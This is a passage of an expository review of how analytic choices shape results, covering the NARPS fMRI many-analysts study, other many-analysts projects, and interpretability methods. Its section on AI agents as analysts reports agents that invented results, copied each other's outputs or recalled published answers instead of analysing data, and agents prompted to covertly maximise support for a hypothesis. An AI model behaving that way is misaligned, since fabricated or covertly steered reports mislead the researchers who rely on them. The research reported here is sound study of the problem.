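The teams still disagreed because some of their maps already had higher values than others. Any fixed cut-off falls between the higher and lower values, and changing it mainly changes which teams are above it. When the organisers used a different standard correction, which aims to keep false positives to 5% of the voxels that pass, the share of teams supporting hypothesis 2 rose from 39% to 77%.

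The rule for deciding whether a region counted as active probably mattered too. One small cluster anywhere in the region was enough for a yes, and the vmPFC region contained 3,402 voxels, compared with 173 for the ventral striatum. Under the common rule, support rose for all four vmPFC hypotheses and fell for both striatum hypotheses. The organisers also could not apply the most common fMRI correction, because it requires a smoothness measure that the teams had not submitted.

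A cut-off can magnify even trivial differences between maps. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) analysed the NARPS data for hypothesis 2 with one pipeline and 47 participants, then repeated the analysis, removing one more participant each time. One removal cut the number of significant clusters by 25%, and another raised it by 18%. One cluster vanished and later came back. The full maps barely changed, and they stayed highly similar even with only 17 participants.

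### Combining the teams' maps

Since the full maps had so much in common, the organisers also combined them in an image-based meta-analysis, which pools the teams' values at each voxel and tests whether the pooled value is greater than zero. It found significant voxels somewhere in the brain for every hypothesis except the ninth. It also found evidence in the predicted region for hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6, although for three of these, most teams had answered no.

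Part of this gain probably came from a more lenient cut-off. The organisers judged the combined map by the same correction under which 77% of the individual maps had supported hypothesis 2. However, the combined map did not confirm hypothesis 1, even though 59% of the individual maps supported it under that correction. The combined map included the seven opposite-sign maps, which may have pulled the pooled value down.

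Stouffer's method, the usual way to pool results, averages the z-values from K studies and multiplies the average by √K. If 20 separate experiments each find a modest z of 1, the combined z is about 4.5, because 20 independent samples rarely all lean the same way by chance. That reasoning doesn't apply to 20 analyses of one experiment, because they share the same noise.

*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* measures how strongly the maps correlate and corrects for it when combining them. Suppose 20 maps contain no real effect and correlate with each other at 0.8. The variance of their average is (1 + 19 × 0.8)/20 = 0.81, but Stouffer's method assumes the maps are independent, which would make it 1/20, or 0.05. A two-sided test at the 5% level would then give false positives about 63% of the time. The corrected method divides the average by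 its true standard deviation, here 0.9, so 20 maps with a z of 1 combine to a z of about 1.1. In simulations with 20, 50 or 100 pipelines and no real effect, Stouffer's method produced far too many false positives whenever the pipelines were correlated, while all five corrected methods kept the false-positive rate at about 5%.

Three of the five methods treat every pipeline equally. The other two give less weight to pipelines that closely resemble others, which in theory extracts the most information. On the 24 hand-movement pipelines, all five methods gave nearly the same result, marking 28% to 31% of voxels as significant (p < 0.05, without correction for the number of voxels). On the maps from 55 NARPS teams for hypothesis 1, the equal-weight methods marked 9% to 14% of voxels, and the other two marked 48% and 60%.

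Most of the extra voxels came from the opposite-sign group. A method that gives more weight to unusual maps also gives more weight to maps that are unusual because someone made an error. The equal-weight method is therefore generally recommended, though it still gives maps with errors the same weight as the others.

### The case that NARPS showed agreement

Some researchers think the field has drawn the wrong lesson from NARPS. In *Highlight Results, Don't Hide Them*, Taylor, Reynolds and colleagues (2023) compared the teams' maps for all nine hypotheses with and without thresholds. A few maps differed and a few had inverted signs, but most showed similar patterns. The researchers described the variability as "mainly a varied strength of agreement rather than disagreement".

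Taylor and colleagues argued in 2025 that thresholding caused most of the apparent disagreement in NARPS. They wrote that researchers overwhelmingly cite the study as evidence that different pipelines give different results, although its organisers had also reported that the full maps were similar. Thomas Nichols, a corresponding author of the NARPS paper, was one of Taylor's co-authors.

With values below 3 hidden, three of nine teams' maps for hypothesis 1 looked almost empty. When those values were made visible, two of the three had a clear pattern that resembled the other teams' maps. The third was close to zero everywhere, so it really did differ from the rest.

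Their remedy, transparent thresholding, keeps the cut-off but still shows the rest of the map. Regions that pass appear in solid colour with an outline. Everything else fades as its value falls, so near misses stay visible and very weak values almost disappear. In one of their examples, from an attention task, a conventional figure shows a single active region on the right side of the brain. The transparent version shows a weaker response at the matching place on the left, so a reader would no longer conclude that only the right side was involved. They also constructed three other maps, including one that looked like noise, that would produce exactly the same conventional figure.

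Taylor and colleagues support the NARPS organisers' call to share full maps but think sharing is not enough, because few readers will download a map to check a figure. They give the example of the NARPS paper, whose message of poor reproducibility is still repeated even though they published a reanalysis of the public maps three years later. Practice may be changing, since *The splendour of unthresholded brain maps* (Misic, 2025) describes a new trend towards working with full maps, which used to be uncommon. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) have since published their case in *Nature Methods*.

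### What agreement among maps can establish

The evidence suggests that most teams found similar patterns, but those patterns could still be wrong. The teams analysed the same scans, so a chance pattern in the data would appear in most of their maps. Teams can also share a mistaken modelling choice. If leaving out response times distorts the results, for example, the 44 teams that did so could agree because their maps contain the same distortion.

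"Varied strength" also understates how much the teams disagreed. With 100,000 voxels tested, a z-value of 2 is weak evidence and a z-value of 5 is strong evidence, so teams whose z-values differ this much disagree about whether the data support the hypothesis. They may still agree about how strongly the brain responded, because a z-value also depends on how much noise a pipeline leaves in the data. The NARPS maps can't be used to check this, because pipelines scale their data and models differently. Their estimates of response size often come in incompatible units, so the comparisons had to rely on test statistics. Taylor and colleagues recommend that researchers also publish the estimated responses, in units such as percentage signal change.

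Hanson (2022), in *The Failure of Blobology*, agrees that asking for a yes or no was a source of the teams' disagreement, and rejects the claim that NARPS shows fMRI is fundamentally flawed. But he doubts that shared data and better pipelines will make results valid. He would rather stop testing separate locations and model how brain regions work together as networks.

The yes/no answers still matter because such decisions become the claims in published papers, and readers mostly act on stated conclusions. *Go Figure* describes how a simple message spread from a well-known study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and found "active" voxels, which disappeared once they corrected for the number of tests. The researchers said so repeatedly in the text, but their only figure showed the uncorrected result, and people still cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable.

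A transparent figure would help readers see that two teams with opposite answers had nearly the same map, but readers would still have to decide whether the hypothesis holds. When clinicians object that they need definite regions, Taylor and colleagues reply that the clinician is the expert and should judge from fuller evidence. This moves the decision from the analyst to the reader. Neither Taylor and colleagues nor the NARPS organisers tested whether readers given the same full map would reach the same conclusion.

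## Other many-analysts studies, with human teams and with AI agents

Teams in other fields have disagreed in much the same way as the NARPS teams, even over data that would fit in a spreadsheet. So NARPS does not seem to be an unusual case, even though its teams looked for weak signals in small brain regions after many processing steps.

### Football, immigration and finance

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the referees they had met during their careers. For each of 146,028 player-referee pairs, the dataset listed the number of matches and red cards. Two raters who did not know the research question judged the players'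 skin tone from photographs.

The organisers expressed every team's result as an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means the darkest-skinned and lightest-skinned players have the same odds of a red card. The median across teams was 1.31, meaning the darkest-skinned players' odds were 31% higher. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the expected direction, and nine found no significant effect.

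That range makes most of the teams look further apart than they were. The two largest estimates had huge margins of error (one interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66), and the middle 15 estimates all lay between 1.21 and 1.39. As in NARPS, teams with similar estimates could reach opposite conclusions, and larger estimates were not always significant. One team estimated that the odds were 28% higher but found no significant effect, because its interval ran from 0.77 to 2.13. Another found a significant effect with an estimate of only 3%, because its interval ran from 1.01 to 1.05.

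The teams used 21 combinations of control variables. During the project, one team leader noticed that controlling for a player's league and club might explain some of the non-significant results. Analysts debated whether those controls were defensible, because the dataset recorded each player's current club and league, while the red cards came from his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these controls to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version to keep.

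The question could also be read in more than one way. An analyst could compare all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned ones, or compare only players who were alike in position, height and other respects. Both comparisons fit the wording but measure different things. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) argue in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that some of the apparent disagreement in many-analysts studies may come from teams estimating different, equally defensible quantities.

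None of the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, or other analysts' ratings of each analysis explained much of the variation in the football results. Unlike the NARPS teams, the football teams read descriptions of one another's methods, received comments from about five other teams on average, and could revise their work before the final round. Silberzahn and colleagues expected this to bring the teams closer together, but the final results still varied this much.

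Two larger studies found similar variation. Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test one hypothesis about immigration and social policy. The teams disagreed even about whether the effect was positive or negative, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). Menkveld and colleagues (2024) gave 164 finance teams the same market data and six hypotheses about how well the market worked. The spread between teams' results, which Menkveld and colleagues named the "non-standard error", was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

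### What more teams can average out

The non-standard error measures how much an estimate would change if a different team analysed the same sample, whereas an ordinary standard error measures how much it would change with a new sample. Published papers usually report only the ordinary standard error.

Suppose each team's estimate has standard error s, and analytic choices make the estimates vary across teams with standard deviation τ. If these two sources of error are independent, the total uncertainty in one team's estimate is √(s² + τ²). When τ equals s, as it roughly did in the finance study, the total is 1.41s, so a confidence interval based on s alone is about 29% too narrow.

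Averaging over K teams reduces the uncertainty from analytic choices (τ) but not the uncertainty from the sample (s), because every team has the same data. In *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis for Many-Analysts and Multiverse Studies*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) show that the uncertainty of the average should be √(s² + τ²/K), which is 1.05s for ten teams when τ equals s. An ordinary meta-analysis gives 0.45s, overstating the evidence in the same way as Stouffer's method. The paper's method avoids this by giving each team's result a weight of 1/K, so that the data count only once.

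The method needs only each team's estimate and standard error. Bartoš and colleagues chose it partly because some other methods would require the organisers to rebuild and rerun every team's model, which is often infeasible.

Many-analysts studies already take a lot of work. The football project lasted about 20 months and involved 61 analysts and four organisers. Gao and Xiao report that the finance study took 343 researchers about 27 person-years, or roughly four weeks of work each. Participants also drop out. Not all of the 77 researchers who first showed interest in the football data joined a team, and four of the 33 teams that submitted a first report did not submit a final one.

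### A brain-imaging study that reported more agreement

The fNIRS Reproducibility Study Hub (FRESH) applied the NARPS approach to functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures brain activity by using near-infrared light to detect changes in haemoglobin. fNIRS is cheaper and more portable than fMRI, and researchers can use it with infants and with people who are moving around. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (Yücel, Luke and colleagues, 2025), 38 teams analysed two datasets. As in NARPS, no two teams used the same pipeline. Overall, nearly 80% of teams agreed on the group-level results.

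Agreement in FRESH was about the same as in NARPS, where on average 80% of teams reached the majority conclusion on a hypothesis. The NARPS organisers presented this as substantial disagreement, while the FRESH organisers presented it as encouraging. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because FRESH used simpler tasks and different kinds of hypotheses.

FRESH had seven group-level hypotheses, all about how the brain responds to speech, noise and silence. At least 80% of the teams reached the same conclusion on five of them. Agreement was high on some hypotheses that earlier studies had strongly supported or contradicted. Earlier studies strongly supported the hypothesis that speech activates the left auditory cortex, and 81% of teams confirmed it. They strongly contradicted the hypothesis that silence activates the visual area at the back of the brain, and 80% of teams rejected it.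 But only 58% of teams confirmed that speech produces a larger response than noise in the left auditory cortex, although earlier studies strongly supported that too.

Most teams rejected the four hypotheses with weaker support, even though the organisers expected them to be true. Some of the agreement between teams was therefore on answers that the organisers thought were wrong. These teams may have been right, or the effects may have been too weak for their analyses to detect. FRESH cannot show which explanation is correct, because nobody knows the true answers.

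Teams that were more confident in their analysis skills agreed more with one another. Among the confident teams, 90% found the expected response to speech in the left auditory cortex, compared with 60% of the less confident ones. Confidence correlated only moderately with years of fNIRS experience (0.36), so the evidence that experience itself produces agreement is indirect. The test of whether confident teams agreed more (p = 0.015) treated pairs of teams as independent, although each team belongs to many pairs, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

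Data quality mattered in the second dataset, in which ten people tapped their fingers. Teams had to decide for each person whether the tapping had activated the motor cortex on the opposite side of the brain. Yücel and colleagues divided the ten people by signal-to-noise ratio, or how clearly the signal stands out from random variation.

| Hypothesis | Expected answer, six people with clearer signals | Expected answer, four people with noisier signals |
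|---|---|---|
| Tapping the left hand for 2 seconds activates the motor cortex | 52% of teams | 31% of teams |
| Tapping either hand for 2 seconds activates it | 58% | 41% |
| Tapping either hand for 2 or 3 seconds activates it | 59% | 47% |
| Tapping for 3 seconds activates it more than tapping for 2 | 21% | 24% |

On the first three hypotheses, all strongly supported by earlier research, more teams found the expected effect in people with clearer signals. Even for those people, only a little over half of the teams found it. Averaging across a group hides this problem because it cancels out much of the noise in individual recordings.

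The FRESH organisers had no more success than the NARPS organisers in identifying which analytic choices caused the disagreement. Across the 47 tests (seven group-level hypotheses, plus four hypotheses for each of ten people), two choices were each linked to the answers in nine tests: averaging the signal after each stimulus instead of fitting a regression, and testing individual sensor channels instead of whole regions. About two significant links per choice would be expected by chance. But none of the links remained significant after the organisers corrected for the number of tests.

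Both datasets also came from published studies. The organisers told teams not to consult the original results, but some teams may have known them. Analysts of less familiar data may agree less. Sanz-Robinson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source platforms to investigate analytical flexibility in neuroimaging*, describe a study in which 42 teams outlined bundles of nerve fibres in the same brain scans. Different teams' outlines for the same person varied more than one team's outlines for different people.

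### Running every pipeline by computer

Recruiting teams shows how much real analysts vary, but a multiverse analysis is better at showing why. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) published the results of the 24 pipelines whose hand-movement maps split into one group for SPM and another for FSL. The pipelines also differ in smoothing width, handling of head movement and model of the blood response. The dataset also covers movements of the feet, the tongue and the other hand, and includes results for 1,000 random groups of 50 people for each pipeline and movement.

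This dataset allowed a test that was not possible with NARPS. In *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines*, Germani, Rolland and colleagues (2025) drew two random groups of 50 people from the same population, so any consistent difference between the groups had to come from the analysis. They processed each group with a different pipeline and checked whether any voxel differed significantly between the groups. They repeated this 1,000 times for each pair of pipelines. A valid test should find a difference at most 5% of the time.

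When both groups went through the same pipeline, the test found a difference less than 3% of the time. When one group had a smoothing width of 5 millimetres and the other a width of 8, the rate was between 7% and 16% in the FSL software package and between 3% and 5% in SPM, the other package. A study that varied smoothing in only one package would have missed this difference between them. Changing the model of the blood response had the largest effect. In SPM, it pushed the rate above 5% at every setting when the researchers tested for a difference in one direction.

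Germani and colleagues describe their 24 pipelines as a controlled but incomplete part of what researchers could do. They varied only how the software processed each person's scans and used the same group-level analysis for all pipelines, so their results contain no variation from how an analyst compares groups. The results also lack the unplanned variation that NARPS captured, such as modelling errors and different borders for the vmPFC. The movement task is the simplest in its collection, and researchers chose it because its effects are strong and reliable.

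### Replacing the teams with AI agents

Researchers have recently tried to combine the variety of a many-analysts study with the ease of a computer-run one. They give the data to AI agents, language models that can write code, run it, read the output and revise their approach. The agents make their own analytic choices, as human teams do, but a researcher can run hundreds of them in a day.

Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents on a task modelled on the finance study. The agents used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each agent tested six hypotheses about trading in an American fund that tracks the S&P 500, using data from 2015 to 2024. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents worked in isolated environments because they had found and copied one another's results in trial runs without isolation.

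The agents disagreed, often for reasons that a person could identify. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by about 6% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by almost 5%. Both can be correct, since the price of a share rose over the period. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation between agents on trading volume. For market efficiency, agents that used one family of measures found trends with opposite signs depending on whether they took absolute values before fitting.

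Bertran and colleagues had AI agents run 4,946 analyses on three datasets: the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow down experienced programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. The agents used the survey to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely. The researchers told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so that agents given the same dataset would answer the same question. Estimates still varied widely. On the voter survey, even analyses that passed a validity check gave effects in opposite directions.

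The agents' instructions also varied. Some agents received a neutral prompt, and others were told that the hypothesis was probably false or probably true. Two further prompts told agents to look for supporting evidence. The milder one asked for the most supportive analysis that was still defensible, and the stronger one told agents to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis without mentioning this in their reports.

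| | Change in the share of agents that supported the hypothesis, from the sceptical prompt to the strongest confirmation-seeking one |
|---|---|
| Voter survey | 34 percentage points |
| Trial of AI tools for programmers | 66 percentage points |
| Football | Between these two |

Telling agents that the hypothesis was true or false made little difference, but asking them to search for support changed the conclusions a great deal. Similarly, the human analysts' prior beliefs explained little of the variation in their results in the football study. Bertran and colleagues changed only the prompt, so they could attribute the shift to it. Organisers of a study with human teams cannot do this, because they cannot assign a team its motives. The choice of model also mattered, more for the football data and the programming trial than for the voter survey.

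### Filtering out invalid analyses

Agents make mistakes that human teams would rarely make. In trial runs, some agents invented results, and others recalled the published answer to the football question instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another AI model audit every analysis. The auditor read the complete record of each run, including code and output, checked whether the report matched it, and scored the methods. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 analyses, or 67%.

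| Model that did the analysis | Rejected, neutral prompt | Rejected, strongest confirmation-seeking prompt | Rejected, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% | 48% |

The auditor caught many of the analyses in which an agent had searched for a favourable result, so removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap between prompts. Some gap remained because many of the biased analyses were defensible on their own, and an auditor that looks at a single analysis cannot see the others that the agent tried and might have reported.

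The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models under study and the one whose analyses were rejected least often. Sonnet may be the best analyst of the four, or it may be lenient towards work that resembles its own. It did, however, reject almost half of its own analyses under the strongest prompt. A different auditor would help to separate the two explanations.

Gao and Xiao tried to reduce disagreement through review, as human researchers do. After the first round, AI reviewers commented on each report and the agents revised their work. In response, 42% of agents changed their measure, but the spread of results hardly changed. The agents then saw the five highest-rated reports. Within the kinds of measure on which they converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but mostly because agents copied the reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars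 switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had been settling on the better measure, most would have switched in the same direction.

Their later system checks analytic choices before any results exist. One agent reads a published paper and its data and lists the choices an analyst could have made. A separate agent rates each option against fixed criteria, without knowing its result. Across ten published papers in business and economics, the agents listed 1,857 options and rated 281 of them invalid. The system then ran 1,755 specifications. The share that kept both the published effect's direction and its statistical significance ranged from zero in two papers to 78%. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative.

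These figures depend on the rating agent's standards. In three of the ten papers, the agent judged the paper's own main choice invalid. The ten papers are also not a random sample, since the researchers picked five of them deliberately or while building the system. The results show that some published conclusions depend on choices their readers never learn about, but they don't show how common this is.

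### Robust findings in medicine

Findings in cancer research held up better in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026). Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues divided the results of 20 published papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry, into 2,190 claims. An AI agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims. Missing or revised data accounted for most of the failures, and the agent's own errors accounted for about 11% of them.

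A set of agents then looked for choices that could change the papers' conclusions. For each paper, they selected up to 20 choices, proposed defensible alternatives and reran the analysis, changing one choice at a time. They flagged a potentially major change in 55 of 579 findings (9.5%). Medical experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases and found that nine did not show an important change under a defensible alternative, while the tenth needed further review. If those ten are typical, around five of the 55 flags would hold up, or about 1% of the findings tested.

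Several things may explain the contrast with the business papers. Liu and colleagues tested only findings that the agent had fully reproduced, which left out about a third of them. Changing one choice at a time also misses cases where two choices matter only in combination, as smoothing and software did in the fMRI pipelines. Finally, many of the effects are large, and they are precisely measured because cancer registries record hundreds of thousands of cases a year. As Gelman and Loken argued, flexible analysis does little harm under those conditions.

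The expert review shows that many of the agents' alarms were false, but it cannot show how many problems the agents missed, because the experts saw only the choices that at least one agent had flagged.

### Shared blind spots

The main doubt about AI analysts is that agents built on the same model may all overlook the same things. All 150 Claude agents in the finance experiment fitted a straight-line trend to the data, while 58% of the human teams in the original study had measured relative changes instead. Gao and Xiao suggest that their instructions may be partly responsible, since the instructions asked for an average yearly change. A researcher who had run only the agents would not have learned of the other approach from them.

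A result can also look more robust than it is when analysts make the same choices. Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents using OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 measured trading volume in shares. The middle half of their estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points a year. The Claude agents had split between shares and dollars, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 points.

Models from the same company can differ in this way too. On market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one kind of measure and all of the Opus agents chose another. Using several models therefore covers more of the possible choices than running many copies of one model, which mostly repeats the same few. But mixing models cannot reveal a habit that all of them share. Bertran and colleagues point out that models may inherit blind spots from their training data, and different companies train on much of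 the same text. An AI auditor may likewise miss an error that it would have made itself.

Human analysts also share habits. For example, 44 NARPS teams ignored response times. Human analysts also know the conventions of their field, which an agent may not. Bertran and colleagues leave open how much the choices of AI and human analysts overlap.

Disagreement among agents is therefore stronger evidence than agreement. If agents reach opposite conclusions through defensible choices, the conclusion depends on those choices, whoever makes them. Agreement may mean that the result is robust, or that the agents all made the same choice.

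## The choices behind an interpretability result

A claim such as "these 26 attention heads find the indirect object" results from a series of decisions, just as a NARPS team's yes or no did. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose five principles for drawing conclusions about mechanisms. They base all five on another principle, that before inferring anything, a researcher should ask how much her interpretation depends on how she made the measurement. To answer that, she needs a list of the choices she made.

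### Testing a circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe any ablation test of a circuit by six choices.

1. Granularity. The researcher decides what counts as a component. She can use whole attention heads and MLPs, the blocks that process each position in the text separately. She can split each head into its three inputs (query, key and value), go down to the individual neurons inside the MLPs, or use sparse features like those an SAE finds.

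2. Component type. Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later component that reads it. Ablating an edge changes only what one component passes to one other. Ablating a branch changes a single complete path from the input to the output.

3. Replacement value. The options are zeros, random noise, the component's average activation over a set of prompts, or its activation on one different prompt, which Miller and colleagues call resampling or patching. Averages and resampled activations remove only what varies between the prompts.

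4. Token positions. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researcher can ablate a component at every token or only at some, such as the second "John".

5. Direction. She can run the model on a normal ("clean") prompt and damage its activations. Or she can run it on a corrupted prompt, for example one with different names, and put back activations from the clean prompt.

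6. Set. She can change the circuit itself or everything outside it.

Together, direction and set determine what a good circuit should do in the test.

| Prompt | What the researcher changes | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Damages the circuit | The model fails |
| Corrupted | Restores the circuit | The model succeeds |
| Clean | Damages everything else | The model still succeeds |
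| Corrupted | Restores everything else | The model still fails |

The researcher also has to choose a metric. Published studies have used the difference between the scores for the right and wrong answers, the share of correct answers, measures designed for one task, and KL divergence, which measures how much the model's whole set of predictions has changed.

Researchers can calculate the same metric in more than one way. Suppose the full model's gap between the right and wrong name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1.5. The circuit's gaps total 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. But the circuit recovers 75% of the gap on the first prompt and 150% on the second, an average of 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues point out that averaging the percentages is also possible.

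### Counting the combinations

Miller and colleagues' examples include four granularities, three component types, four replacement values, and two options each for token positions, direction and set. That gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations before the researcher chooses a metric.

Not all of these combinations are sensible. Branch ablation often takes too much compute, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through any one of 12 heads or skip them all, which makes 13^12, or about 23 trillion, paths even without the MLPs. Dropping branches leaves 256 combinations. Restoring a clean signal requires activations from the clean prompt, so it can't be done with zeros, noise or averages. Excluding those cases leaves 160 combinations.

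The circuit's definition rules out more options. Miller and colleagues argue that a researcher who describes a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges, and that one who specifies token positions should ablate at those positions. This fixes the granularity, component type and token positions. The researcher can still damage activations in four ways or restore them in one, either inside or outside the circuit, which leaves ten tests. Four possible metrics for each test bring the total to 40 combinations. Miller and colleagues say there is often no clearly correct method for making these remaining choices.

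The count could also be larger, because each option can be carried out in several ways. "Average activation", for instance, depends on the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts for each sentence template, and Miller and colleagues used 100 prompts in total for one of their comparisons.

These figures cover only the testing of a circuit. To find one automatically, a researcher also chooses a search algorithm, a cut-off for importance, a random seed and the number of prompts. *CircuitKIT* checked its software on IOI by running six search algorithms on nodes, with a threshold setting of 0.3, a seed of 42, 256 prompts for finding the circuit and 256 for evaluating it.

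### Seven studies and seven methods

Miller and colleagues also compared the methods of seven published studies and found that each differed from every other in at least one respect.

| Subject of the study | Units | What the researchers changed | Replacement value | Tokens | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | Clean prompt | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual associations | Layers | Nodes | Clean prompt | Specific | Restore the circuit |
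| IOI | Heads | Nodes (paths when searching) | Average | Specific | Damage the rest |
| Automated circuit search | Heads, MLPs | Edges | Corrupted prompt | All | Damage the rest |
| Python documentation | Heads | Nodes | Clean prompt | All (specific when searching) | Restore the circuit |
| Comparing numbers | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | All | Damage the rest |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Paths | Corrupted prompt | Specific | Damage the rest |

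Some of the differences are small. The studies of number comparison and sports players differ only in the tokens they ablated. All seven studies tested the circuit by either restoring it on a corrupted prompt or damaging everything else on a clean one. None damaged the circuit itself to check that the model failed, at least in the procedures that Miller and colleagues summarise.

The IOI and Python studies searched for their circuits with one method and tested them with another. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of edges but measured its faithfulness by ablating nodes, a less specific test.

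Researchers can have good reasons for using different methods. Those who studied sports players, for example, wanted to locate where the model recalls a fact, not to find the complete circuit. The seven studies also covered different tasks, so comparing their methods cannot show whether a different method would have produced a different circuit. The comparison does show that two published scores may come from different tests even when both are called faithfulness.

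### Building and reading a sparse autoencoder

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder make choices when they train it, decide which features are active, and work out what the features mean. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe many of these choices in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies.

The researcher first chooses a layer and whether to read the residual stream there or only what a single attention layer or MLP adds to it. She then chooses the dictionary size and sparsity level of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Sparsity is usually measured as the average number of features active on each token. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features at three sparsity levels, which gives up to six SAEs for a single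 layer.

An SAE's activation function determines which features it uses for each token. ReLU, the simplest, sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest, and the training of a ReLU SAE penalises total activity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values for each token. BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of tokens instead, so some tokens get more features than others. JumpReLU sets values below a learned cut-off to zero.

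The type of SAE affects when a feature counts as active. In a ReLU SAE, any value above zero counts unless the researcher sets a higher threshold, while in a JumpReLU SAE, a learned cut-off already removes weak values. The way a researcher scales the dictionary also changes the size of every feature's value, so a threshold of 1 could be strict for one SAE and lenient for another.

The training text matters because an SAE can only learn features for things that occur in it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe methods that sample text differently to capture rare concepts. Researchers also decide which tokens to leave out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and padding tokens.

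Most people who use a public SAE did not make these decisions. Two teams that download the same collection share its training text, activation function and excluded tokens, so agreement between them does not show whether their result depends on those choices.

To label a feature, researchers usually give a language model examples of text on which the feature is active and ask for a description, which depends on the examples they choose. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings on this choice. Using only the examples on which the feature is most active gives a short, specific label that may miss what the feature does at lower levels of activity. Random examples cover more varied contexts, and examples drawn from every level of activity can make the label too broad.

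Researchers also choose how many examples to show, which model writes the label and how to score it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that every major SAE paper has adapted this procedure differently. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues scored all 4,096 features in one of their SAEs, using the strongest examples and random samples from different levels of activity. For later SAEs with 1 million to 34 million features, researchers could score only a random sample.

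A researcher who ablates an SAE feature to see what it does also has to choose whether to keep the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation it fails to reproduce. Suppose one number in the residual stream is 10, the SAE reconstructs it as 9, and the feature contributes 2 of that 9. Subtracting the feature from the original gives 8. Replacing the original with the edited reconstruction gives 7, which mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of the SAE's error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error in place, so that the change comes from the feature alone.

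### Training a probe

A probe has fewer parts, but the researcher still decides which layer to read, which tokens to use, what kind of classifier to train, and which examples to train it on. For example, she can use the activation at the last token, average the activations over all tokens, or train the probe to weight some tokens more than others.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used SAE features to train probes on 113 tasks, reading the last token that was not padding. Each probe was a logistic regression limited to one, two or five features, selected on the training data, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The final average counted every task equally. A researcher could reasonably have changed any of these settings.

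Whether SAEs appear useful for probing can also depend on the baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that studies of whether SAE features make better probes than the original activations have used different baselines. Some compared SAE probes with a classifier that used only the last token, while others also included a stronger classifier that used all the tokens.

### Choosing the prompts

Circuits, SAEs and probes all depend on the text a researcher runs through the model. For IOI, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names, so that the answer was sometimes the first person mentioned and sometimes the second. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of corrupted prompts can change an experiment's result, and advise researchers to try several kinds.

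A seemingly unimportant detail of the prompts can greatly change a result. If Moghadasi and Ghaderi had left keys out of their list of objects, they would have measured GPT-2 small's accuracy as 92.5% instead of 79.7%, and they would have had no reason to investigate feature 17,491.

### Unreported, unvaried and varied choices

For any of these choices, researchers may leave out which option they used, report it without trying others, or try several and report all the results. Readers can see how the result varies across options only in the last case.

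If a choice is unreported, others cannot repeat the analysis exactly. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Qwen Scope, another public collection of SAEs, filters out unusually large activations, but that the exact cut-off is not specified.

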